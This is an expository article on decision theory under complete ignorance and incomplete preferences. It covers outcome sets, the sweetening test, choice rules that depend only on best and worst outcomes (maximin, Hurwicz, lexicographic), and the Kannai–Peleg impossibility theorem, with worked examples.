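# Choosing Between Actions When Preferences Are Only Partly Known and Each Action Has a Set of Possible Outcomes

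## Actions described by sets of possible outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose given its beliefs and values. In its standard form, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for its desirability and a number for its probability, then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average desirability. In many everyday choices, the agent has neither number. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) describes a man named Bob who wants to learn the piano. Mary offers him a place in a class of three for 20 dollars, and Carl offers one-to-one lessons for 35. Asked which he prefers, Bob would probably say that he does not know and must first attend the trial lessons. Suppose he can still list the possible outcomes of each option. In Mary's class, he would have good company and make either steady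 or slow progress. With Carl, he would either progress fast or get bored and quit early. Bob does not know how likely these outcomes are, and he cannot score them because he has never decided how much he values company relative to speed.

An action is something the agent can choose to do. An outcome is a result the agent cares about, and the outcome set of an action contains every outcome the action could lead to, as far as the agent knows. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) uses R(a) for the outcome set of an action a, which always contains at least one outcome. A decision problem is a collection of available actions. For each decision problem, a choice function picks the actions the agent may take, possibly more than one.

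Only one outcome in an action's set occurs, and the agent does not choose which. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, show that the ranking of sets depends heavily on this assumption. If x is better than y and chance decides between them, then x for certain is better than "x or y", which is better than y for certain. If the agent will later choose from the set, "x or y" is at least as good as x alone, and it is better for someone who values freedom of choice or expects their tastes to change.

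To prefer x to y is to judge x more desirable than y. Preference is usually defined using the relation "at least as good as", as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). An agent prefers x to y when x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The two are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and unranked when neither is. An agent with at least one unranked pair has incomplete preferences.

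A utility function u assigns each outcome a real number such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that every pair of outcomes is ranked, and transitive means that x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. The function represents only the order of the outcomes, so averages of its values are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with a short example. Utilities of 2 and 4 average 3, and utilities of 0 and 5 average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

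Averaging the scores of outcomes requires a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful, and the usual way to get one is to ask about gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok scores 3/4. A full utility function built this way requires a great many comparisons, some between gambles the agent will never face.

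### Two gaps in knowledge

Bob does not know which outcome will follow from each action, and he does not know how to rank the outcomes. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) distinguishes state uncertainty, where the agent does not know the facts that determine the outcome, from ethical uncertainty, where the agent does not know what the outcome is worth ("ethical" covers whatever matters to the agent, moral or not). The statistician Leonard Savage's omelette example involves only state uncertainty. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. She knows what will happen in either case and how much she would mind. A car buyer who has read every specification of the latest Porsche and Ferrari faces ethical uncertainty if he knows the relevant facts but still cannot tell whether speed matters more than safety.

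Some uncertainty about value comes from uncertainty about facts. A person may be unsure what a Porsche is worth because they do not know how fast it goes. They can split "win a Porsche" into several outcomes, one for each possible speed, and their uncertainty is then about which outcome will occur. The uncertainty that remains after every such split is about value alone. Bradley and Drechsler hold that this remaining uncertainty can be only partly converted into factual uncertainty, and that trying to convert it makes the factual uncertainty more severe.

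Either gap leaves an action with a set of possible values, where the standard theory needs a single number. Suppose boredom and an early end scores 0 for Bob and fast progress scores 10. If he were sure that steady progress in company is worth 8 to him and slow progress in company 6, he would be unsure only about which outcome each action would bring. Mary's class would be worth 6 or 8, and Carl's lessons 0 or 10. Suppose instead that Bob knows Mary's class will bring steady progress but is unsure how much he cares about company. The class again has two possible values, 8 if he cares a great deal about company and 5 if he cares little. If he is unsure about both the outcome and his preferences, and slow progress is worth 6 or 3 depending on the same question about company, the class could be worth 3, 5, 6 or 8. In general, the set of possible values for an action a contains u(x) for every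 outcome x in R(a) and every utility function u that fits what the agent knows of their own preferences.

An agent can sometimes rank two outcomes even when their ranges of possible values overlap. Steady progress is worth 5 or 8 and slow progress 3 or 6, depending on how Bob settles the value of company. Steady progress is better in both cases, by 8 to 6 or by 5 to 3, because one answer about company fixes the scores of all the outcomes together. An agent can find such rankings by comparing outcomes under one complete utility function at a time, as economists do for an investor whose utility function is only partly known.

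### Four levels of information about outcomes

Agents differ in how much they know about what produces outcomes. A state of the world is a possible condition that the agent does not control, such as rain or dry weather. Ben Larbi and colleagues sort models of choice by the information each one needs, from most to least. The right-hand column uses the example of a walk, which will be comfortable in any weather if the agent takes an umbrella. Without one, it will be very comfortable if the weather is dry and miserable if it is wet.

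| Level | What the agent knows | How the agent can compare the strolls |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic uncertainty | The states and a probability for each | Weigh each outcome by the chance of its weather |
| Plausibility order | The states, and which are more plausible than others | Go by the more plausible weather |
| Strict uncertainty | The states | Compare the two strolls in rain, then in dry weather |
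| Complete ignorance | Each action's outcome set | Compare {very comfortable, miserable} with {comfortable} |

Suppose the very comfortable stroll is worth 10, the comfortable one 8 and the miserable one 0. With a 10 per cent chance of rain, going without the umbrella averages 9, which is better than the 8 from taking it. With a 30 per cent chance, going without averages 7, so taking it is better. An agent who knows only that dry weather is more plausible than rain might follow a rule of the kind Boutilier proposed in 1994, which considers only the most plausible states. That agent leaves the umbrella at home however miserable a soaking would be. An agent who knows only which states are possible can see that the umbrella helps in rain and is a slight nuisance otherwise, but needs a further rule to weigh one against the other.

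Moving from states to outcome sets loses no information in this example, because the umbrella has the same result in all weathers. When both actions have several outcomes, the agent no longer knows which outcome of one would occur alongside which outcome of the other. Barberà and colleagues acknowledge this loss but give reasons for using outcome sets anyway. There may be too many states to consider. The number of states may also be arbitrary, since anyone can split "rain" into "rain on a Monday" and "rain on another day", and a rule that counts states would then give rain more weight without justification. Ben Larbi and colleagues add that some agents cannot envision the states at all. Many of the rules for this level depend only on an action's best and worst outcomes.

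The labels vary between authors. Some use "complete ignorance" when the agent knows the states but nothing about their likelihood, and Barberà and colleagues use "complete uncertainty" when the agent knows only each action's set of possible outcomes.

### Unranked and equally good

An agent who prefers neither of two options may rank them equally or not rank them at all, and a single choice will not reveal which. In *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, Sauro (2017) imagines a starving diner who must choose between pipi cruschi and stigghiola and knows nothing about either dish. Asked whether they like the two equally, the diner will say "How can I know?" but will happily let a coin decide, just as someone who likes them equally would. If preference is just a pattern of choices, these two cases are the same, and preferences are complete by default because the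 diner has to order something. Most philosophers instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, so an agent can choose between two options without having judged how they compare.

The sweetening test distinguishes equally good options from unranked ones by slightly improving one of them. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, so the agent must now prefer the improved option. If the agent still has no preference, the original options were unranked. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, apply the test to an afternoon out. An agent has no preference between a picnic and bowling, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. This makes the picnic slightly worse, so if the outings had been equally good, the agent would now have to go bowling. Some people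 would still have no preference between the outings, even though they prefer the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one, and Bales and colleagues see no strong grounds for calling them irrational.

In another, much graver case, a person can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling, but only to relatives of flood victims. The person would rather have the counselling than not, but the offer doesn't help settle whom to save.

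No utility function can represent the agent's preferences in the picnic example. The cheaper picnic must score higher than the more expensive one, so bowling can match the score of at most one of them. Bowling must then score higher or lower than the other, which implies a preference the agent does not have. Standard decision theory therefore gives no advice to people with incomplete preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave axioms for expected utility in 1944, recognized this difficulty. In a passage Sauro quotes, they allow that it may be more realistic to admit people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

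A sweetening that decides the matter does not prove that the options were equal, since some improvements are large enough to rank a previously unranked pair. A sweetening can also fail to decide the matter because the agent cannot detect the differences involved. Someone who tastes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, may call every pair of neighbours equal and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Equality in that loose sense does not carry over from one comparison to the next, so a failed sweetening would show little. This explanation is less natural for the outing, where the agent notices the ten cents and cares about them.

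### Unknown preferences and incomplete ones

A dollar off Mary's class would probably not sway Bob, but his preferences may still have no real gap. He may already have a settled preference for one kind of teaching, which the trial lessons would reveal. The sweetening test shows that an agent does not regard two options as equally good, but it cannot show whether the agent has a hidden ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three cases. In the first, observation or introspection can lead to only one ranking, which was there all along. In the second, the agent could arrive at any of several rankings, and nothing determines in advance which. In the third, the gap never closes, as for a person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

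Bradley and Drechsler doubt that people always have an existing preference to discover. In their view, someone who wonders whether to take up the violin or fencing is not trying to work out an existing taste, because they would learn to appreciate either pursuit by taking it up. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen similarly distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or reflection could remove, from assertive incompleteness, which is itself the conclusion of the agent's reasoning.

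Someone choosing on another person's behalf may also know only part of that person's preferences. Sauro describes Alice, who wants a software agent to sift a long list of smartphones for her. Even a user who could rank every phone is unlikely to have the patience to state the whole ranking, so the software must work from a partial one. It can then make a mistake about what she wants, which a question to her might prevent. If Alice really has no preference between two phones, there is no preference for the software to get wrong, and further questions would only press her to invent an answer.

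Theorists disagree about whether rationality permits real gaps in preferences. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete. Bales and colleagues reply that completeness demands coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, while people can carry out only finitely many computations. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs only the judgements a person actually makes. Most decision theorists add that it must be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements, especially transitivity.

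### Maximal and best options

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no best option. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Suppose the available options are x, y and z. If x and y are unranked relative to each other and both are better than z, then x and y are maximal but neither is best, and z is not maximal. Every best option is maximal, and every maximal option is best when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

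Maximal options also exist in more cases than best options do. If there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences never run in a circle, then moving repeatedly from any option to one the agent prefers must eventually end at a maximal option. Under the same conditions there may be no best option, though an incomplete ranking can still have one. Someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E has a best option without ranking the other four.

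Sen argues that reasoned choice needs only a maximal option. In his example, Ashraf can prevent one of two terrorist acts, the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh with no loss of life or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as he can and find neither act at least as bad as the other. He may still judge the destruction of all Syria worse than that of Nineveh, so an incomplete ranking can still rank many outcomes. Sen denies that such gaps come from a lack of common units, since a person who loves bananas and hates apples can choose the banana without measuring either. He also thinks that an agent need not wait for a ranking that might still be found. In the philosophical legend, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. One stack may well have been larger, but the ass should still have gone to either. Sen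 (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the general point that a choice may have to be made before judgement is complete.

The rule may exclude very few options, since an agent who ranks hardly anything will find almost every option maximal. The rule also requires a ranking of the options themselves. When each option has a certain outcome, the agent's preferences provide that ranking, and Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that a rational agent must then choose a maximal option. But actions such as Bob's have sets of possible outcomes, and a ranking of single outcomes does not by itself rank the sets. The problem is even harder when the outcomes are unranked too, as in Caspar Hare's case of two boxes holding prizes that the agent cannot compare.

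## Two actions with known outcomes and unknown states

An agent who can rank each individual outcome can also rank some sets of outcomes without knowing anything about the states behind them. Ben Larbi and colleagues start with four outcomes, A, B, C and D, listed from most to least preferred. Action a could lead to A or C, and action b could lead to B or D. Suppose for now that the agent does know the states, and there are two.

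| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | A | C |
| Action b | B | D |

Action a is better in both states, so the agent should choose it. An agent who knows only the sets {A, C} and {B, D} cannot reason this way, because the outcomes in those sets could be matched to the states differently.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | A | C |
| Action b | D | B |

Now b is better in state 2, because B is better than C. Ben Larbi and colleagues conclude that without the states, the original reason to prefer a no longer holds.

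There is still a weaker reason to choose a over b. The best outcome of a is better than the best outcome of b, and the worst outcome of a is better than the worst outcome of b, so a might dominate b statewise. But b cannot dominate a, because b leads to B at best in any state where a leads to A. More generally, for any two outcome sets S and T, some arrangement of states makes S at least as good as T in every state exactly when the best outcome of S is at least as good as the best outcome of T and the worst outcome of S is at least as good as the worst outcome of T. Pairing the best outcome of S with each outcome of T, and each outcome of S with the worst outcome of T, gives such an arrangement.

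In other cases, we can clearly rank two actions only if we know the states. For example, if action p has the outcome set {A, B, D} and action q has {A, C, D}, p may dominate q when there are three known states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action p | A | B | D |
| Action q | A | C | D |

With four states, the same two outcome sets allow q to dominate p.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
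|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action p | A | B | D | D |
| Action q | A | A | C | D |

An agent who knew the states would choose p in one case and q in the other. But p and q tie in both cases under a rule that depends only on the best and worst outcomes, because each has A as its best outcome and D as its worst.

### Why only the best and worst outcomes count

Ben Larbi and colleagues show that two axioms lead to rules of exactly this kind. They assume that the agent can rank all outcomes without ties and that every action has a best and a worst outcome, which always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. They also assume that the agent always finds at least one action acceptable, and that for any set of outcomes there is a conceivable action with exactly those outcomes.

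Axiom α (alpha) applies when actions are removed from a decision problem. If any of the actions the agent would have chosen remain, the agent must choose exactly those actions. Someone who would accept either the fish or the pasta, but not the soup, must still accept either when the soup runs out. If the fish runs out instead, they must choose the pasta.

Under axiom β, if every outcome of one action is at least as good as every outcome of another, and the same further outcome then becomes possible for both, the first action must still be at least as good as the second. The axiom must use "at least as good as" rather than "better than" because its main application compares sets that share an outcome.

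That application is the paper's first lemma, which holds that any action is exactly as good as one that could lead only to its best or its worst outcome. For {A, B, D}, the proof takes two steps:

1. Compare {B, D} with {D}. Both B and D are at least as good as D. Adding A to both sets shows that {A, B, D} is at least as good as {A, D}.
2. Compare {A} with {A, B}. A is at least as good as both A and B. Adding D to both sets shows that {A, D} is at least as good as {A, B, D}.

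So the two sets are equally good. The proof works for any outcome set if A stands for its best outcome, D for its worst, and B for everything in between.

Axiom α gives a complete and transitive ranking of the actions. The ranking is complete because the agent accepts at least one action from every pair. To see that it is transitive, suppose the agent would accept x when the alternative is y, and y when the alternative is z. Offered all three, the agent must accept x, because α requires them to accept y if they accept z, and x if they accept y. By α again, they must accept x when the only alternative is z.

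Combining these results gives the main theorem. A choice rule satisfies α and β if and only if it ranks pairs (m, M), where m is an action's worst outcome and M is its best, and chooses the actions whose pairs rank highest. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and improving m or M must never lower a pair's rank.

The theorem settles the opening case in favour of a. Since C is at least as good as D, adding B to both shows that {B, C} is at least as good as {B, D}. Since A is at least as good as B, adding C to both shows that {A, C} is at least as good as {B, C}. By transitivity, {A, C} is at least as good as {B, D}.

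This does not yet make a strictly better than b, because a rule that permits every action in every decision problem satisfies both axioms but gives no guidance. Ben Larbi and colleagues therefore consider a strict counterpart of β. If every outcome of one action is better than every outcome of another, the first must remain strictly better when both gain the same further outcome. With this addition, improving an action's best or worst outcome always improves the action, as long as the other extreme gets no worse, so a is strictly better than b.

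### Five rules that use only the extremes

The theorem allows many rules. To compare five of them, suppose Bob can choose from five piano courses and can score every outcome from 0 to 10.

| Course | Possible values | Worst | Best | Midpoint of worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

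The worst-case rule, or maximin, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It picks the actions whose worst possible value is highest, here Courses 1 and 2. The best-case rule picks the actions whose best possible value is highest, here Courses 4 and 5.

A lexicographic rule ranks actions by one criterion and uses another only to break ties. If Bob compares worst values and then best values, he chooses Course 2. If he compares best values and then worst values, he chooses Course 4. Ben Larbi and colleagues call these rules Minmax and Maxmin respectively, so their "Maxmin" is not maximin.

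The Hurwicz rule scores an action as w times its worst value plus (1 − w) times its best value, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A higher w means more caution. With w = 1/2, Course 3 wins with a score of 6, and it still wins for any w between 1/3 and 3/4. Bob takes Course 2 if w is above 3/4 and Course 4 if w is below 1/3. The rule is the same as the worst-case rule when w = 1 and the best-case rule when w = 0.

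The plain worst-case and best-case rules fail the strict counterpart of β. A is better than B, but the worst-case rule ranks {A, D} and {B, D} equally because D is the worst outcome in both. Both lexicographic rules satisfy the strict axiom, as does the Hurwicz rule for any weight strictly between 0 and 1.

The worst-case rule can also be extremely cautious. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a bet on a bag with unknown contents. You pay a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters written in green ink, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. The worst-case rule requires you to refuse the bet, since losing a penny is worse than losing nothing. If value is proportional to money, the Hurwicz rule requires you to accept it unless the weight on the worst outcome is above roughly 0.99999999.

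All five rules prefer {A, C} to {B, D}. They can disagree when one action has both a better best outcome and a worse worst outcome than the other. *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings* (Bossert and Slinko, 2004) uses such disagreements to compare how averse agents are to uncertainty. One agent may prefer either B or C for certain to {A, D}. Another may prefer B to {A, D} but {A, D} to C. The second agent is less averse to uncertainty, because they will give up a certain C for a chance of A despite the risk of D.

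The Hurwicz rule averages scores. Unlike the other four rules, it therefore needs the distances between scores to be meaningful, so an agent who can only rank outcomes cannot use it.

### Earlier results with states and continuous outcomes

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. He was interested more generally in rules that depend only on an action's best and worst outcomes, and he and Kenneth Arrow later characterized these rules for agents who know the possible states. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz 1977) does not assume a fixed list of states and gives no state a special position.

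They impose four conditions, which Denœux (2019) sets out in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. The first is α. The second is that relabelling states or actions must not affect the choice. The third is that merging two states must not affect the choice if each action has the same result in both. The fourth, a dominance condition, is that an agent who would choose an action must also accept any available action that dominates it, and an agent who would reject an action must also reject any action it dominates.

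The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the proof. The notation (0, 10) means an action worth 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2.

1. By relabelling, (0, 10) and (10, 0) are equally good.
2. Splitting state 1 into two states makes no difference, so (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) are equally good.
3. By relabelling again, (10, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. By transitivity, so are (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10).
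4. For any x between 0 and 10, (0, x, 10) is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and at most as good as (0, 10, 10). All three are therefore equally good, and x makes no difference.

The actions in step 3 have the same outcome set, {0, 10}. Arrow and Hurwicz need the conditions on relabelling and merging to show that such actions are equally good. Ben Larbi and colleagues describe actions only by their outcome sets, so actions with the same set must be equally good. Their approach can therefore cover agents who have no list of states, and it uses β in place of the conditions on states.

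Further conditions can narrow the family of rules. Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) reviews two results by John Milnor. Only the Hurwicz rules remain if the choice must also be continuous and must not depend on the zero point or unit of the utility scale. Only the worst-case rule remains if the agent must welcome hedging, meaning that whenever they would be willing to choose either of two actions, they would also be willing to choose an available action whose value in every state is the average of the two.

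The hedging condition leads to the worst-case rule because only an action's worst and best values matter. The actions (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) are equally good, and their average in each state is (0, 5, 5). The agent must find this average at least as good as the originals, even though its worst value is still 0 and its best is only 5. Repeating the argument lowers the best value to 2.5, and so on towards 0. By continuity, "0 or 10" is no better than 0 for certain. An agent who likes to hedge but also cares about an action's best outcome must therefore give up one of the other conditions.

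Milnor's results use a utility scale built from preferences over gambles. Maskin finds it a little odd to require preferences to obey probabilistic axioms in a theory that rejects probabilities. When he drops this requirement, Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem still holds, but the result that singles out the Hurwicz rules does not. The theorem supports the lexicographic rules just as strongly as the Hurwicz rule, though Denœux sees it as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule.

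*Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) studies agents who choose between vague descriptions, such as "a hotel near the station", that could apply to many different things. It shows that two axioms on preferences between descriptions are enough to characterize the worst-case rule. Under these axioms, an observer can also use the agent's preferences between descriptions to recover their ranking of particular outcomes.

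Nehring and Puppe (1996), in *Continuous extensions of an order on a set to the power set*, study outcomes that vary continuously, such as sums of money. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, states their two conditions, context independence and continuity. Under context independence, if x is at least as good as y, adding x to a set is at least as good as adding y to it. Under continuity, tiny changes in outcomes must not make the ranking of sets jump. The two conditions hold exactly when a set's place in the ranking depends only on its best and worst outcomes, changes continuously with them, and never falls when either improves.

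For example, raising the middle value of {0, 5, 10} towards 10 never makes the set worse, and in the limit the set becomes {0, 10}. So {0, 10} is at least as good as {0, 5, 10}. Lowering the middle value towards 0 never makes the set better, and the limit is again {0, 10}. So {0, 10} is also at most as good, and the two sets are equally good.

Bob cannot use this argument because his list contains only a few separate outcomes. Ben Larbi and colleagues point out that context independence alone allows some strange rules, including one that always prefers the action with the most possible outcomes. When outcomes vary continuously, continuity excludes that rule because two outcomes can move closer until they become one. With a short list of separate outcomes, β has to exclude it instead.

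### Why α excludes incomplete preferences

In Bales and colleagues' picnic example, an agent prefers the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one and does not rank bowling against either. Offered all three outings, the agent can choose the cheaper picnic or bowling, which are the maximal options. If the cheaper picnic is no longer available, axiom α requires the agent to go bowling, because bowling was acceptable before and the more expensive picnic was not. But both remaining outings are maximal, since the agent prefers neither to the other, so an agent who chooses among maximal options may pick either.

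Maskin splits α into two conditions, both due to Sen. Under the first, an option chosen from a larger menu must also be acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. Choosing maximal options always satisfies this condition, because removing alternatives cannot create a better one. Under the second, if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, then both or neither must be acceptable on any larger menu. The picnic example violates this second condition, because the more expensive picnic and bowling are both acceptable as a pair, but adding the cheaper picnic rules out only the more expensive one. The condition would be reasonable if agents accepted both options only when they were equally good, but an agent may also accept both because they are unranked.

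The conflict arises even for an agent who can rank every individual outcome. Suppose the agent judges one outcome set better than another only when its best or worst outcome is better and neither is worse. The sets {A, D} and {B, C} are then unranked, since {A, D} has the better best outcome and {B, C} has the better worst outcome. {A, D} and {C} are unranked for the same reason, but {B, C} is better than {C}. These three sets have the same structure as the three outings, with {B, C} as the cheaper picnic, {C} as the more expensive one and {A, D} as bowling. To satisfy α, the agent would need to set how much the best outcome counts relative to the worst, for example with a Hurwicz weight.

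An agent who rejects α can still ignore the middle outcomes, because the lemma about extremes uses only β. If "at least as good as" is transitive, the agent can replace any outcome set with its two extremes in every comparison, even if some sets are unranked. Giang notes that Nehring and Puppe's theorem also covers incomplete rankings of sets. Bossert and Slinko prove the same lemma from different axioms, also without requiring completeness. Without α, the agent is not guaranteed advice in every case. They can still choose a over b in the opening example, but they may have no preference between a safe action and a risky one.

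When the ranking of single outcomes is incomplete, an action may have no worst outcome. This happens if two of its outcomes are unranked against each other and both are worse than all the others. Neither the theorem nor any rule that has to compare worst outcomes covers such an action. The best-case rule still works if the agent can identify and rank the best outcomes.

Axiom α also excludes some rules that produce complete rankings. Denœux gives an example in which minimax regret is used to choose between four investments under three economic scenarios. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest.

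| Investment | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 71 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 45 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 27 |

Investment 2 has the smallest maximum regret. If we add a fifth investment that pays 100 in scenario 2 and nothing otherwise, the best possible result in scenario 2 rises from 96 to 100. This raises investment 2's maximum regret to 30, while investment 4's remains 27. The agent therefore switches from investment 2 to investment 4, even though they don't choose the new investment. α seems a more reasonable requirement here than in the picnic example, because nothing about investments 2 and 4 has changed.

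### Is it reasonable to ignore the middle?

Suppose A is worth 10, B 9, C 1 and D 0. The rules based only on the best and worst outcomes treat {A, B, D} and {A, C, D} as equally good, although a middle value of 9 seems much better than 1. Anyone who prefers {A, B, D} has to reject β.

Getting 10 for certain is at least as good as "9 or 10". The disputed step uses β to infer from this that "0 or 10" is at least as good as "0, 9 or 10". A person might accept the premise but reject the conclusion because they think a third possible outcome makes 0 less likely. Giving every outcome equal weight supports this objection, since "0 or 10" then averages 5 and "0, 9 or 10" averages about 6.3.

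But an agent in complete ignorance has no reason to think that a longer list makes each item on it less likely. Ben Larbi and colleagues interpret complete ignorance as meaning that every probability distribution over an action's outcomes is possible. The actions "0 or 10" and "0, 9 or 10" could then each have any average value from 0 to 10. The number of outcomes on a list also depends on how finely someone describes them. An agent with some reason to think that 0 is less likely when 9 is possible is not completely ignorant, and should use that information. This is a good defence of β for agents who know only outcome sets, but most real agents know more.

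The defence is weaker when the agent knows the states. In step 3 of the proof above, (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) came out equally good, although the second action is better in state 2 and equal in the others. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses essentially the same steps as an objection. He proves that no rule can satisfy all five of the following conditions:

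- The ranking of options is transitive.
- Adding another option does not change how two options compare.
- Swapping the results of an option between two states, neither of which is more probable, leaves it equally good.
- Splitting a state into two identical states makes no difference.
- An option that is better in some state and at least as good in every other is better overall.

The worst-case and Hurwicz rules violate the last condition, statewise dominance. Gustafsson would keep statewise dominance and let the splitting of states matter, even though the way people divide the world into states seems arbitrary. He suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but admits this would probably create a huge number of states.

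No rule for outcome sets can avoid this violation of dominance by giving more weight to middle outcomes. Both (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) have the outcome set {0, 10}, which has no middle outcome. Describing the actions by their outcome sets removes the information that distinguishes them, so an agent who knows the states should check for statewise dominance before discarding the states.

Such an agent still violates one of Gustafsson's other conditions. If splitting states makes no difference, (10, 10, 0) is on a par with both (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10), although (0, 10, 10) is better than (0, 0, 10). This resembles the picnic example, where improving one option did not make it better than another. The agent might say that options on a par are unranked rather than equally good. Gustafsson finds this implausible for options that differ only by a swap between two states, because each advantage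 of one is exactly matched by an advantage of the other.

Another response is to deny that equal goodness is transitive. *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* (Jaffray and Cohen, 1980) develops rules of this kind, in which the choice depends mainly on the best and worst outcomes and, to a lesser extent, on the events that produce the outcomes. Arrow and Hurwicz exclude this lesser effect by requiring equal goodness to be transitive. *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* (Congar and Maniquet) also requires transitivity only for strict preference, and it keeps a strong form of dominance. With its other conditions, including indifference to duplicate states, only three rules remain: a cautious one, its optimistic counterpart and a neutral one that combines the two.

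## Ranking the sets built from six outcomes

Suppose an agent has ranked six outcomes, A to F, from best to worst without ties. These outcomes form 63 non-empty sets, and the agent wants a complete and transitive ranking of them. Two axioms look reasonable when chance will pick one outcome from the set. Under set dominance, a set improves when it gains an outcome better than all its members, and gets worse when it gains one worse than all its members. Under independence, if one set is better than another and both gain the same new outcome, the first must still be at least as good as the second. Kannai and Peleg (1984) proved in *A note on the extension of an order on a set* that no complete and transitive ranking of the 63 sets satisfies both axioms.

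Having more than six outcomes doesn't help, because the agent would still have to rank the sets built from any six of them. Ties between outcomes don't help either if six of the outcomes are strictly ranked.

Independence resembles axiom β from the previous section, but it also applies when neither set lies wholly above the other, as with C for certain and {B, E}. The proof depends on such comparisons.

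Peter Fishburn pointed out to Kannai and Peleg that each axiom alone excludes a familiar way of scoring sets. Suppose A is worth 10, B 9 and D 0. Adding scores violates set dominance, because {A, B} totals 19 and {A} totals 10, although the possibility of B only makes things worse. Averaging violates independence, because {A} averages more than {A, B} (10 against 9.5), but adding D to both sets reverses the order (5 against about 6.3). Kannai and Peleg were surprised that the two axioms together exclude every other method too.

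### Every set ties with its two extremes

The proof starts with the lemma from the previous section that a set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. If the ranking is transitive, set dominance and independence imply the lemma in much the same way as β does. For {A, B, C, D}, set dominance ranks {A} above {A, B, C}, because adding B and then C makes the set worse each time. Adding D to both shows that {A, D} is at least as good as {A, B, C, D}. Set dominance also ranks {B, C, D} above {D}, and adding A to both shows that {A, B, C, D} is at least as good as {A, D}, so these two sets tie.

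It follows that improving a set's best or worst outcome while leaving the other unchanged always improves the set. For example, {A, D} ties with {A, B, D}, which is better than {B, D} by set dominance. Similarly, {A, C} is better than {A, C, D}, which ties with {A, D}.

### The contradiction

Kannai and Peleg's argument, slightly rearranged, asks where {B, E} belongs relative to C and D, the two outcomes between B and E.

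1. Suppose C is better than {B, E}. If both gain F, {C, F} must be at least as good as {B, E, F}, which ties with {B, F}. But {B, F} is better than {C, F}, because it has a better best outcome and the same worst one. So C is not better than {B, E}, and since the ranking is complete, {B, E} is at least as good as C.
2. Suppose {B, E} is better than D. If both gain A, {A, B, E} must be at least as good as {A, D}. But {A, B, E} ties with {A, E}, which is worse than {A, D}. So {B, E} is not better than D, and D is at least as good as {B, E}.
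3. By transitivity, D is at least as good as C. But set dominance ranks {C} above {C, D} and {C, D} above {D}, so C is better than D.

Adding F gives both sets the same worst outcome, so only their best outcomes matter, which favours the risky set. Adding A gives them the same best outcome, which favours the safe one. The proof therefore needs an outcome at each end, a pair between those, and two different outcomes between that pair. With only five outcomes, A to E, the only pair with an outcome above it, one below it and one between is {B, D}, and it can tie with C without creating a contradiction. Barberà and colleagues credit Bandyopadhyay with showing that complete rankings satisfying both axioms exist for five outcomes or fewer.

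### Impossibility with three or four outcomes

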